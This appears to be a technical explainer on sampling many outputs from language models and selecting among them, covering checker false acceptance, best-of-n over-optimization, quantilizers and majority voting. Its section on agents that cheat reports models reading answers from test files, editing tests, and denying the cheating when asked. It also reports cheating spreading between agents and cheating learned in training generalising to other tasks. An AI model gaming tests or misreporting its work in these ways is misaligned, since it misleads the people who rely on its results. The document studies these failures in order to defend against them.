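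In a later version, Watts and Sokol added a mathematics problem in which a user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. With checkers, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong.

They also prove that, with well-chosen settings, the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checkers. By their estimate, the bot could reach one failure in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. The proof requires at least one safe output to have a higher approval rate than any unsafe one. The operator can then set the required share of approvals between those two rates, and with enough checkers, almost no unsafe output will pass.

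Nobody can confirm that condition for every possible output, as Watts and Sokol acknowledge. They based the bot's estimate on 50 replies. If 1% of replies leaked the key in a way that fooled every checker, a sample of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time. The checkers would keep approving such replies however many votes the operator collected.

The results show that some bad replies are more likely to be approved than others. An estimate that gave every bad reply the same chance of approval predicted a failure rate of 2.2%, while one that used each reply's own approval rate predicted 4.2%. The measured rate was about halfway between the two.

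Iyengar found a much larger effect with eight AI judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six judges. An average judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, so if the judges' mistakes were independent, only about 15% would have passed six or more. The judges were different models but tended to make the same mistakes.

Whether extra votes help depends on how they change both kinds of acceptance. Let $F_k$ be the chance that a majority of $k$ judges accepts a wrong answer, and $T_k$ the chance that it accepts a right one. Extra votes lower the ceiling on success exactly when

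$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

In an example from Iyengar, 40% of answers are right, and all judges accept the same 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing. A judge accepts convincing wrong answers 75% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, which gives an accuracy ceiling of 56%. With very many judges, the majority accepts every convincing wrong answer, or 60% of wrong answers, and the ceiling falls to 50%.

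A stricter rule would help in this example. If three judges all have to approve, a convincing wrong answer passes only 42% of the time, and the ceiling rises to 70%. The condition in Watts and Sokol's proof holds here, because the best right answers have an approval rate of 100% and the convincing wrong ones 75%. A simple majority fails because its threshold is below 75%. But no voting rule can reject a wrong answer that every judge always approves.

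On real tasks, the effect of voting varied. On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate with 64 samples by 4.8 percentage points.

Agreement among AI judges therefore can't replace measuring how often they are wrong together. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about asking one judge repeatedly. A second checker is most useful if it works differently, for example by running the program on new inputs instead of reading it again.

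### Agents that cheat on the test

A wrong answer can pass because the test happens to miss its mistake, but an agent can also make a test pass without doing the task, for example by looking up the expected answer or editing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. On a task the agent rarely solves, cheating may be the main way to pass. If it solves a task honestly in 2% of runs and cheats undetected in 4%, resampling until the test passes will end with a cheating run two times out of three.

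In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst.

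At 4.1% per run, the chance of at least one cheating run in twenty is

$$1 - 0.959^{20} \approx 57\%,$$

if the runs are independent and equally risky. That may be far too high for twenty runs of the same task, because 4.1% is an average over scenarios. If the model almost always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, the average would be about the same, but twenty runs of a randomly chosen scenario would include cheating only about 4% of the time. An operator needs to know the rate on the task at hand.

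Cheating can account for a large share of passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from files in the test system.

Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating. The strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the prompt increased cheating in four. Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable check either. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

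Operators often show an agent its earlier attempts so it can learn from them, but this can spread cheating from one attempt to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents working in teams. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. If an agent cheats in one attempt, the operator should start the next without any record of that attempt.

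The agent also shouldn't be able to read or change the tests that decide whether it passes. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark, checks for this kind of cheating with hidden tests, AI judges, a search for edited test files, and human review. An operator can run the same checks on any attempt that passes, especially one that follows many failures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

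### When false acceptances become training data

A false acceptance in a finished product affects one answer, but in training it can affect every later answer of the same kind.

Rao and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected. In each round, the model draws $N$ answers to each of thousands of problems, and the next round starts with the improved model. A larger $N$ yields more training pairs, but many of the extra ones come from hard problems, where false acceptances are common.

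With 16 samples per problem, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on five mathematics benchmarks reached 21.5% after one round and fell to 20.7% after four. With only two samples per problem, it ended at 21.7%. Qwen3-4B, a stronger small model, ended higher with 16 samples (57.8%) than with two (56.7%). These differences are small.

The researchers then replaced the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the problems. With 16 samples, the model found an answer matching the false "0" 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two samples. But the model trained with two samples had a final score of only 12.7%, compared with 19.1% for the one trained with 16. Drawing fewer samples let fewer errors into the training data but also left the model with too little good data.

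Rao and colleagues did slightly better by correcting mistakes instead of searching further. If two samples both failed, they showed the model its failed attempt and the expected answer, and asked for a corrected solution. They kept the correction only if the model could reach the same answer again from the reasoning alone. This gave Llama a final score of 22.2% with clean answers and 20.4% with the corrupted ones.

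Training a model on samples that passed by cheating may make it cheat on other tasks too. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. The models' rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect in ordinary training could be much smaller. Even so, developers have good reason to check accepted samples for cheating before training on them.

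### Measuring false acceptance and setting a limit

An operator can set the limit on attempts with a small trial:

1. Collect tasks like the ones the system will face, and find a better way to judge the answers, such as a much larger test suite or expert review. The model must not have access to it.
2. Draw a batch of samples for each task, using the same model, prompt and settings as in real use. Iyengar usually used 32 per task.
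3. Run the ordinary checker on every sample, then apply the better check to those that pass. Look at the results for each task separately, because false acceptances often cluster in a few tasks with poor tests.
4. Put each task's samples in random order and find the first one that passes. Count the right and wrong first passes at attempt one, attempt two and so on, as in the table of 1,000 tasks above. Repeat with many random orders and average the counts.
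5. Decide how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. For each possible limit, add up the right answers and subtract the wrong ones multiplied by that cost, along with the cost of computing. Choose the limit with the highest total, which may be zero.
6. In use, stop at the first pass. If the limit runs out, submit nothing and hand the task to a person or a stronger model.

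Iyengar's results support using a trial to choose a plan. A plan based on half of the tasks came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan for the other half, whereas every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Those comparisons counted only right answers, so they don't show how well a trial works when wrong answers carry an extra penalty.

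A small trial can easily miss rare false acceptances. If none of 30 accepted answers turns out to be wrong, the true share of wrong answers could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 accepted answers without an error to be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. An operator who can't get that many expert reviews should assume a higher rate when choosing the limit, and start by reviewing the answers that passed on later attempts.

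## Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples

No test can pass or fail a letter to a customer. An operator who wants the best of several drafts often has only a proxy score, a number that stands in for the quality people actually want. It usually comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n:

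1. Draw $n$ samples from the model.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the sample with the highest score.

With more samples, the score of the chosen output keeps rising, but its true quality may fall after some point. Researchers call this over-optimization.

### Why the top score misleads

The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that best-of-n has the same problem. The top-scoring sample may just be the one with the most inflated score, and each extra sample is another chance to draw an inflated score.

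Suppose a model drafts replies to customers. Of its drafts, 89% are ordinary and score 5, 10% are good and score 8, and 1% score 9 because they make a pleasing promise that the company can't keep. Best-of-n returns a good draft if the samples include at least one good draft and no draft with a false promise, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.89^n$.

| Samples | Good draft returned | False promise returned |
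|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 20 | 72% | 18% |
| 50 | 60% | 39% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |

The chance of choosing a good draft peaks at about 73% with 23 samples. Best-of-n sampling continues after a good draft is found, so a bad draft with a misleadingly high score can replace it. With a pass-or-fail test, extra attempts never lower the chance of submitting a right answer, because the search stops at the first pass.

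Random error in the score doesn't always cause such a fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 samples then has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8, and the best of 1,000 has averages of 4.6 and 2.3. On average, half of the winning score is error, but quality still improves with more samples. Quality can fall as samples are added if extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, because the top scores then mostly go to outputs of ordinary quality. It can even fall below that of a single sample if bad outputs get a disproportionate share of the highest scores, as they do with the false promises.

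Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. They assume that the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Accuracy rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few samples, the averages matter most. With many, the more spread-out group produces the top score. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

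$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad \text{where } g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

If right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, $n^*$ is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, $n^*$ is about 3,000. Because such a small difference in spread can change the limit this much, no fixed number of samples is safe for every reward model.

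Yano and colleagues also propose a way to estimate $n^*$ without knowing which answers are right. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and stops sampling early if the curve for wrong answers is wider. The assumption fails when wrong answers score higher on average, and choosing the highest-scoring answer then lowers accuracy even with few samples.

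### How far selection can change the odds

A single sample from a model is equally likely to land at any percentile $u$, between 0 and 1, of the model's score distribution. The best of $n$ samples lands below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. The best sample's percentile so has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, which is at most $n$. Best-of-n can therefore multiply the chance of any output, or any kind of output, by at most $n$.

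If one sample in 10,000 is harmful, the highest-scoring of 100 samples is harmful at most 1% of the time. The rate comes close to this limit only when harmful outputs get the top scores. The false promises get the top scores, so their share rises from 1% with one sample to 9.6% with ten. A score that ranks harmful outputs near the bottom would make them rarer.

Researchers often measure the overall change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made them. For best-of-n it is at most

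$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

and close to that if each possible output is much rarer than one in $n$ and ties in score are rare. The formula gives a drift of 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly because it is an average of logarithms, so it is a poor guide to rare harms. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds only 2.3 to the drift but raises the limit on any harmful output tenfold.

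The factor of $n$ also limits how wrong the winning score can be. If the score's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the chosen sample can be as large as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 could become 0.1 with four samples and 0.5 with 100. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst cases, the quality lost by best-of-n grows at about this rate. A reward model can therefore be accurate on typical outputs and still be badly wrong about the one that best-of-n returns.

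### Early evidence of a rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then used the small models to select outputs and the large one to measure the quality of those outputs.

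Quality rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, it closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. They found that it made accurate predictions.

The formula implies that quality declines slowly after its peak. If the peak is at 100 samples, using 10,000 loses only about a quarter of the gain, and losing all of it would take about five million. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the outputs didn't change where quality peaked.

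This evidence comes from old models and an artificial judge, so the numbers don't carry over to current systems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the study by Gao and colleagues as the closest precedent for its own work. It notes that they found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall when training without a reward model.

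### Does quality have only one peak?

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that true quality typically rises and then falls as $n$ grows. Their theorem says that average true quality can follow only four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise and then a fall, or a fall and then a rise. They assume that every output has a different proxy score, that true quality has upper and lower limits, and that a larger $n$ always shifts probability toward higher proxy scores in a regular way, as it does in best-of-n.

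As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose outputs are good only if their score is between the 20th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.85th and 99.95th. A single sample is then good 40% of the time, the highest-scoring of ten 1.6%, the highest-scoring of 1,000 38%, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 0.7%. Quality falls, rises and falls again, although the case meets all of the theorem's conditions. The conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. This is plausible for many reward models, but an operator would have to check it.

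A single peak in quality is fairly easy to find. The HedgeTune method, from the same paper, takes a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true ratings and calculates the number of samples at which quality stops rising. The ratings can come from people or from a better judge that is too expensive to use routinely. Without true ratings, no calculation can locate the peak, because the proxy score rises both before and after it.

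### A robot choosing among 75 actions

Over-optimization can make a robot hit someone's hand. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They ran 60 task cases ten times each for every setting, covering safe grasping, working near people, and avoiding obstacles and hands.

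The robot repeated the same cycle until it finished the task or had taken 200 control steps:

1. The model sampled up to 75 candidate actions.
2. A checker simulated the next five steps of each candidate.
3. The checker gave each one a safety score and a task-progress score, with equal weight.
4. The robot carried out the candidate with the highest total for five steps.

Because the world was also a simulation, the researchers could add errors to the checker alone. In one condition, its predictions of where objects would be were off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, it predicted that the arm would respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows how often the robot completed the task safely, meaning without breaking any safety rule, and how often it broke at least one:

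| Checker | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| With errors (average of the three) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

More candidates still helped slightly when the checker was faulty. Safe completion improved about half as much as with an accurate checker, but violations fell only about a fifth as much.

Some sharp declines don't show up in the average. On the hardest tasks near people, with a checker that overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the researchers used 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. With an accurate checker, it stayed above 80%.

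Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, so it shows that a decline can happen but doesn't show how common declines are. The predicted score of the chosen actions also fell between 30 and 75 candidates in this group, so a frying-pan task with position errors is a clearer case of the score rising while quality fell. Between five and 75 candidates, the predicted score in that task rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score of the same actions fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never completed the task with the faulty checker, but always did with an accurate one.

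### Why a safety filter didn't help

One remedy is to reject every action the checker predicts to be unsafe and choose the best of the rest. This stops the robot from trading safety for progress, but it can't catch a violation that the checker fails to predict.

To count such misses, the researchers replayed saved decisions from the position-error runs, applying the filter to the first five candidates, then the first ten, and so on up to 75. The filtered choice was unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates, rising to 161 with 75. Larger sets of candidates included more unsafe actions that looked safe and seemed likely to make fast progress.

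Part of this rise may come from which decisions the researchers counted. With five candidates, they excluded 268 decisions where the filter rejected every candidate, whereas with 75, at least one candidate always looked safe. But in runs where the checker misjudged the arm's response, the number of decisions hardly changed and missed violations still rose, from 17 to 50 for a response that was too weak and from 16 to 42 for one that was too strong.

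The filter fails because it relies on the same faulty simulation as the score. A separate check, such as a sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near, could catch what the simulation misses.

### Softer selection

The easiest remedy is to draw fewer samples, which also saves compute. But Huang and colleagues point out that the best number of samples can vary by prompt, and that an operator may have no way to find it.

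Soft selection draws the same $n$ samples but chooses among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. If $r_i$ is the score of sample $i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

This is the formula for sampling tokens, with $1/\lambda$ as the temperature. At $\lambda = 0$ every sample is equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n.

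The randomness in soft selection limits how much a bad score can raise the chance of a harmful output, while best-of-n has no such fixed limit. If scores run from 0 to 1, no sample is more than $e^\lambda$ times as likely to be chosen as another, so soft selection makes a harmful output at most $e^\lambda$ times as likely, however many samples the operator draws. At $\lambda = 2$ the factor is 7.4.

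With the customer replies, soft selection among a very large number of drafts at $\lambda = 1$ returns a good draft 58% of the time and a false promise 16% of the time. Best-of-500 almost always returns a false promise. But best-of-23 returns a good draft more often than soft selection, so soft selection is mainly useful when nobody knows the right number of samples.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy score misleading for only the top 5% of outputs. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft selection still gave results about 10% better than best-of-n.

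The gains for the robot were modest. With 75 candidates, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the checker expected too weak a response, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it expected too strong a one. With position errors, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. Violations fell in all three conditions. The researchers tried four settings and reported the best on the same runs, which adds a small winner's curse of its own. The best setting also differed for each kind of error.

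They also adjusted the weights of the safety and progress scores. On the hardest tasks near people, safe completion rose to 86%, but when the checker predicted too weak a response, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8% across all the test cases. With position errors, the fitting procedure set the safety score's weight to zero, and violations increased.

Another remedy, best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, makes the number of samples random. The operator draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and keeps the highest-scoring of that many samples. This comes close to the best possible trade-off between a high proxy score and a small drift from the original model, with only $\mu$ to tune. But it doesn't make the score more reliable, and true quality still rose and then fell as $\mu$ grew. A harmful output can become up to $\mu + 1$ times as likely as under the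 original model, the same limit as for best-of-n with the same average number of samples.

### Penalties for doubtful scores

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called inference-time pessimism. It sets a threshold $t$ and gives each sample a weight of

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r_i - t}{\beta}\right),$$

choosing $t$ so that the weights average 1. The operator sets $\beta$, and a larger value makes the choice more cautious. For four samples with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.33. The rule then never picks the lowest-scoring sample, and picks the others 8%, 33% and 58% of the time. The method then draws samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

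The weights grow linearly with the score rather than exponentially as in soft selection, so a single very high score has less influence. For any fixed $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that quality stays above a minimum level however many samples the operator draws. The best value of $\beta$ depends on how wrong the reward model is, which the operator usually doesn't know.

They compared the method with best-of-8,192 for a small model, Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and pessimism a similar 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were too small to rule out chance, even though they used the best $\beta$ for each comparison.

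Block, who worked on that paper, later helped develop an alternative. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that pessimism is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike. Their method, called caution, lowers the score of each output according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network on ordinary outputs to predict the reward model's internal state. On unfamiliar outputs the prediction is usually worse, so they subtract its error from the score:

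$$\text{adjusted score} = r - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

They tested it on a small Llama model with up to 512 samples, training the network only on GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
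| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test, but on the two harder tests it would have been better to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar-looking sample.

Part of the improvement may come from ranking badly formatted answers lower, which a program that checks the format might also do. In an example from the paper, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking. The penalty could also reject a good answer because it is original.

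### Picking at random from the top

A quantilizer is designed to limit how much selection can change the odds of an action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed it in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each by its original probability (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). These probabilities might come from what a person would do or from an ordinary model.

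*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule for a quantilizer. It divides the original probability of each action in the top-scoring fraction $q$ by $q$ and sets the probability of every other action to zero. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the average harm that the score leaves out is at most $1/q$ times what it was.

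At $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer can make an output at most 100 times as likely, which is the same limit as for best-of-100. If one in 10,000 of the original outputs is harmful, either rule returns a harmful output at most 1% of the time. But the quantilizer's choice is at the 99.5th percentile of scores on average, while the best of 100 samples is at about the 99th. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why. If no action may become more than $t$ times as likely, a quantilizer with $q = 1/t$ achieves the highest average score, because it gives the top actions exactly $t$ times their original probability and the rest none.

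The customer replies show how much depends on the choice of $q$:

| Rule | Good | Ordinary | False promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer yields far more good drafts than best-of-10 for about the same risk. With $q = 0.01$, the top fraction is all false promises, and the risk reaches its limit of 100 times 1%, or 100%. Picking at random within the top fraction helps only if the fraction is wide enough to include more good outputs than bad ones.

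An operator can approximate the rule by drawing 1,000 samples and picking one of the ten highest-scoring at random. If a fraction $p$ of the model's outputs is harmful, the 1,000 samples contain $1000p$ harmful ones on average, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The probability of picking a harmful output is therefore at most $100p$, the same bound as for best-of-100, but the method takes ten times as many samples.

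The guarantee depends on how often the original distribution produces harmful outputs. If one output in 50 is harmful, a limit of 100 times that rate is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. MIRI names this dependence as a weakness and adds that quantilizers do badly when a situation repeats. For example, an agent that applies $q = 0.1$ separately to each of three steps could make a harmful sequence of steps up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at ten, but an agent often can't plan every step before it starts.

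Carey raises a different objection, that the guarantee about average cost assumes the benefits the score leaves out are limited. If an ordinary action can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, the two may cancel out in the original distribution, and a quantilizer could keep the harms but lose the benefits. In that case, the guarantee about average cost holds only for copying the original distribution. The limit on the probability of any particular harm still holds.

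Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated games with misleading scores. In all three games, they beat a system that maximized the score. But they clearly beat imitation of human players only in a game about a hopping robot, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theory's guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the rule in the theory.

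Excluding the very highest-scoring outputs as well can remove the worst ones, but an operator who doesn't know where the bad outputs lie could just as easily discard the best. With the customer replies, skipping the top 1% and picking from the next 9% would return a good draft every time. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant agrees that such a cutoff works for a single decision if the disasters have extreme scores and the good actions come just below them.

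An operator can base the limit on how often a single sample is harmful. If that rate is one in 10,000 and the operator can accept one in 500, selection may raise the rate by at most a factor of 20, which allows best-of-20 or a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$. Confirming a rate as low as one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples without a single harmful output.

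## Voting among samples when nothing can check them

Some tasks have neither a checker nor a useful score, but an operator can still compare the samples with one another. If nine out of ten attempts at a sum give 25 and one gives 40, 25 is usually the better answer to return. Choosing the most common answer works when a model's right answers agree and its wrong ones differ from one another, but it fails when the wrong ones agree too.

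### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting for language models under the name self-consistency. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Draw several samples at a temperature above zero.
3. Take the final answer from each sample, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

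In one of their examples, the model must work out how far Henry travels between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached 25, the right answer. Different correct methods lead to the same number, while different mistakes tend to lead to different numbers.

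Voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples gave most of the gain.

Voting works only if the reasoning varies. Wang and colleagues also tried 40 different orders of the worked examples in the prompt, decoding greedily each time. This raised the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, only from 17.1% to 19.2%, while 40 ordinary samples raised it to 27.7%. Weighting PaLM's votes by the probability the model gave each sample didn't help. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% when the probabilities were adjusted for sample length, about the same as for a plain vote, and only 59.9% when they weren't.

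Voting requires final answers that can be compared. A program that counts votes must treat "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" as the same answer. Two essays almost never match, so voting on essays requires some way to judge whether they agree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of jurors choose between two verdicts. Each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

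$$\sum_{i>n/2}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if each juror's chance of being right, $p$, is above one half, and 0 if it is below. When each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. At 40%, the figures are 25% and 2%.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for samples that one model draws for the same problem, as Bay and Yearick's measurements showed. The assumption that $p$ is above one half on every problem usually fails. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 90% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 65% of the time. A majority vote over many samples gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so its accuracy is 50%.

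When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, because it only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose 35% of a model's samples give the right answer to a problem, 45% give the same wrong answer, and the other 20% all give different wrong answers. The table shows how often a vote returns the right answer in this case, and how often it does when 45% of samples are right and 35% give the same wrong answer. The last column shows the chance of finding a right answer with a sound checker when 35% of samples are right.

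| Samples | Vote, 35% right | Vote, 45% right | Sound checker, 35% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| 5 | 39% | 59% | 88% |
| 10 | 36% | 64% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |

Voting among a few samples helps slightly even when the most common answer is wrong, because it eliminates the scattered answers. Beyond about five samples, the most common wrong answer wins more and more often.

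Bay and Yearick prove in general that, as the number of samples grows, the vote on each problem settles on the model's most common answer. The vote's accuracy over a set of problems therefore approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong but the right one sometimes appears, more samples push the vote's accuracy toward zero while coverage rises toward 100%.

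They measured this limit with 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting got 45% of the problems right with about 64 samples and hardly changed after that, while coverage rose to 88%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer won without a majority.

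Bay and Yearick suggest choosing the number of samples according to how many different answers the model effectively gives, which they calculate as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_a p_a^2},$$

where $p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. This is a rough guide at best, because the time a vote takes to settle also depends on how close the top two answers are. In the example above, the formula gives about three answers, but it takes roughly 200 samples for the more common of the two leading answers to win 95% of the time. Over a whole benchmark, such close contests matter less, which is why accuracy usually levels off within a few dozen samples.

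### Right answers that a vote can't find

The gap between coverage and voting is even larger in the earlier MATH results for Llama-3-8B, where coverage reached 98%. Iyengar found that majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%, still far above the 27% average for a single sample. Brown and colleagues also tried a reward model, both alone and to weight the votes. When the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

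In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave 441 hard geometry problems to a small Qwen model trained for the task. A weighted vote added up a second model's scores for the samples that gave each answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote's accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. An ordinary majority vote with 16 samples was right 33.6% of the time.

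The next table shows how often two methods chose the right answer, depending on how many of the 16 samples contained it:

| Samples with the right answer | Highest-scoring sample | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 or more | 68% | 76% |

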